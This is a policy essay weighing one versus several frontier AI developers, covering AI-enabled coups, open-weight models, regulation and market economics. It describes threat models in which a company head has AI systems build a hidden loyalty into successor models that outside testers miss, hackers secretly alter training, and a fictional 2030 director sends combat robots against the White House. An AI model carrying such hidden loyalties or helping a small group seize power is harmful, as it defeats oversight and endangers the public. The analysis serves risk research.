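The most serious danger of a single developer is that the people who control it could use its AI to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and that all of these people can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that protection.

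A head of state could openly demand AI systems that obey one person. If military robots replaced soldiers, a small group could order them to act against the government or the public without persuading any troops. Strikes would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' work.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell its AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. The armed forces might eventually install these models without knowing whom they served. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they get a chance to act on them.

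A few people might also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into military robots. They might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

The report combines these dangers in a fictional example set in 2030, when the American government merges all frontier AI work under one director. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, and it builds a secret loyalty into every later system. Outside organisations test the systems but don't detect the loyalty, because the project is so far ahead of everyone else. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House.

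Competing developers would make this plot harder to carry out. Their experts might discover the secret loyalty, and their models might be capable enough to defend against the director's. A developer with competitors also has to sell its best systems to keep its customers, so it can't easily reserve them for a few people.

Competition offers less protection against a head of state who openly demands obedient AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government with several possible suppliers can replace one that refuses its terms. In that case, laws on military AI and people willing to enforce them would matter more than the number of developers.

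Exclusive access is already a practical issue. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic gave early access to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase so they could strengthen their defences. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a sensible precaution but objects that one private company decided who could protect themselves.

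According to the post, competitors and eventually open-weight models are likely to match Mythos, which would end Anthropic's control over access. Having more developers makes it harder for one group to gain an overwhelming advantage, but it also lets more small groups attack important computer systems and cause some damage.

### Is a human takeover as bad as an AI takeover?

Some critics of the coup report think a takeover by people would be much less harmful than one by AI that nobody controls. One commenter in the online discussion of the report supposed that a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. If the human takeover also prevented the AI one, it would be worth having whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. With a 20% chance, for example, the expected loss would fall from 20% to 10%.

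One reply was that the two risks are linked. A human coup succeeds only if the AI obeys the coup's leader, and an AI that obedient probably wouldn't have taken over anyway. In the extreme case, the AI is disloyal 20% of the time and then seizes power whether or not anyone attempts a coup. A coup therefore prevents no AI takeovers and adds a loss of 10% in the other 80% of cases, which raises the expected loss from 20% to 28%.

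Davidson and colleagues consider the two dangers comparably important. According to the post introducing their report, one person ruling the whole world might be even worse than an AI takeover.

The choice between one developer and several depends heavily on how bad a human takeover would be compared with an AI takeover, so people who agree on the probability of each can still disagree about the choice. Suppose that merging the developers lowers the risk of an AI takeover by 3 percentage points and raises the risk of a human takeover by 10. If a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, the merger does as much good as cutting the AI takeover risk by 2 points. If the two are equally bad, it does as much harm as raising that risk by 7 points.

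One commenter suggested, without endorsing the prediction, that leaders might respond to the report by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies and calling it protection against a coup. Another was as afraid of hackers as of insiders, because an intruder who secretly changed a model's training could gain the same hidden control as an insider.

Several of the report's remedies would help regardless of the number of developers. Audits that look for secret loyalties could also reveal an AI with harmful aims of its own, and tighter security would stop both insiders and hackers from tampering with training. The report acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. Such a leader would find it harder to remove competitors, which is a good reason to want more than one developer even if the first is well run.

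### A few regulated developers

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They stress that they are very uncertain. Their considerations fall under race, security and power:

| Concern | Why one project might be safer | Why several might be safer |
|---|---|---|
| Race | It has no Western competitors to outrun | Competitors can expose each other's faults, and a merger might make China race harder |
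| Security | There are fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them | A single project may provoke stronger attacks, and the government could help protect several |
| Power | Rules could require it to sell access widely and accept outside checks | Independent developers limit each other's power, and competition gives the public better access |

The case for a few developers depends on them watching one another. But they could miss mistakes that their models share, and they may all want weaker rules.

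It also assumes that regulators could keep competition from becoming a dangerous race. Hadshar and Davidson think this is feasible, but they admit that good regulation is hard, especially in a field as new as catastrophic AI risk. If regulation failed, the public would face the dangers of the race without the protection that justified allowing several developers.

One possible rule would let governments block unsafe models. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June that frontier models should be tested and audited, and that nobody should release a model that did not meet high safety standards. Wang accepts strong controls on dangerous capabilities. But he argues that a business, not the developer, should have the final say over what AI does in the business's own operations, because it understands the situation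 and bears the consequences. Otherwise a few developers could end up making decisions for thousands of organisations.

Hadshar and Davidson do not say how many developers would be ideal, and they have not modelled the trade-off between the risks. The international plan proposes one project, but its author did not calculate that number. The race models estimate how danger changes as developers are added, but they leave out the risk of a coup and the harm caused when a supplier fails. None of this work supports a claim that three developers, for example, are better than five.

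The number of developers may matter less than how governments divide the work. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly less capable than its best with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. One developer would handle the most dangerous stage, while many companies would compete for customers. Alternatively, several developers could train their own models but need a central body's approval before building a much more capable one.

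They also suggest making the leading developer sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, report that the computing power used for frontier models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If better methods also halve the computing power needed every eight months, they multiply effective computing power by a further 2.8 or so a year, and a tenfold gap equals about 11 months of progress. Competitors would then be less than a year behind the leader, but each sale would create another copy of the weights to guard.

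### Many developers and open models

Supporters of having many developers argue that wide access to AI prevents anyone from dominating the rest. Competition gives developers a reason to sell better systems to more people at lower prices. Open-weight models protect access further, because a developer can't take back a copy that someone has downloaded. Korinek and Vipra add that one person's copy of a trained model doesn't leave less for others, so giving the model away benefits its users most.

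But wide access to ordinary models may not protect the public from a group with a far better one. If the best open model is six months behind the leader, its users may be able to defend themselves, though they might not if AI research speeds up so much that six months makes an enormous difference. The benefit of wide access therefore depends on how capable the available models are, as well as how many people have them.

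Having many developers could also help prevent lock-in, where a situation such as a dictatorship becomes almost impossible to reverse. Hadshar and Davidson argue that people are more likely to explore different kinds of future if power is widely shared. But a catastrophe can be just as permanent. If each developer had an independent 1% yearly chance of causing one, the yearly risk would be about 5% with five developers and 18% with twenty. In practice, a few careless developers would probably account for most of the risk.

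That permanence also makes a careless release harder to correct, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Korinek and Vipra write that open release would no longer be feasible for models that pose severe safety risks. A developer could give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and publish the weights later. This approach would work better against attacks that exploit software flaws, which defenders can repair, than against the use of a model to help make biological weapons.

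Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, propose a different way to spread power. Users would send their questions to a router that chooses among thousands of specialised models, instead of relying on a few general-purpose ones. Other models, called judges, would rate each specialised model for qualities such as accuracy and bias. A small company could then compete by being the best at one task, without paying to train a general-purpose model.

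Six of the ten authors work for Martian, a company that develops routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. It could also shift power rather than spread it, because whoever runs a popular router decides which developers get customers. Many specialised models are adapted from a general one, since that costs far less than training from scratch, so thousands of them might still depend on a few large developers.

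Quirke and colleagues support their use of several judges with Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. AI models share some of their mistakes, so adding judges would help less than the theorem predicts.

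### How many developers can the market support?

Training costs may rule out a large number of frontier developers whatever governments prefer. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap, so a developer with many customers can spread the cost more thinly. If developers split the market equally, the most it can support is:

maximum number of developers = yearly income after running costs / yearly cost of keeping up with the frontier

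If customers pay developers $40 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $4 billion a year to keep up, the market can support ten developers. If the cost of keeping up then grows 3.5-fold a year while the surplus from customers triples, the market can support only six developers after three years. If the surplus quadruples each year instead, it can support 14. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

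The real number is probably lower than the formula gives, because competition reduces prices. In 2024 many observers thought that leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, which would leave nothing to pay for training. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that high costs favour fewer developers, not necessarily just one. If income is more than twice the cost of training, a second developer has a reason to enter.

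A technical lead could also keep growing, because a developer with a better model can use it to write code and run research for the next one. Governments could counter this by making leading companies share research results or give outsiders quick access to their best tools. Korinek and Vipra warn that such measures may conflict with safety, and that governments might have to accept less competition to prevent greater harm.

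The early evidence did not point to a monopoly. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding. When users compared the models' answers, the gap was smaller, and OpenAI's best model could be expected to beat the fourth-placed developer's only 57.7% of the time.

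By Menlo Ventures' figures, sales had become more concentrated by 2026, but the leader had changed. At the end of 2023, products based on OpenAI's models had 69% of the generative AI market. By 2026, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in Menlo's figures for API spending. The two surveys measured different things, but OpenAI's early lead did not guarantee lasting control.

Reflection's first model, Beam, suggests that a new developer with billions to spend on computing power can still get close to the frontier, but it doesn't show that the developer can stay there.

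Public cost estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million and that spending grows about 3.1-fold a year, which implies a cost of roughly $3.8 billion in 2026. The second International AI Safety Report put the cost of a leading model at only hundreds of millions of dollars. Either costs have grown more slowly than the trend, or the public estimates describe older models.

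Developers can also disappear without going bankrupt. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs played an important part in all three. Competition authorities could block such deals to keep the number of developers from falling, but a small developer would still have to fund its next model.
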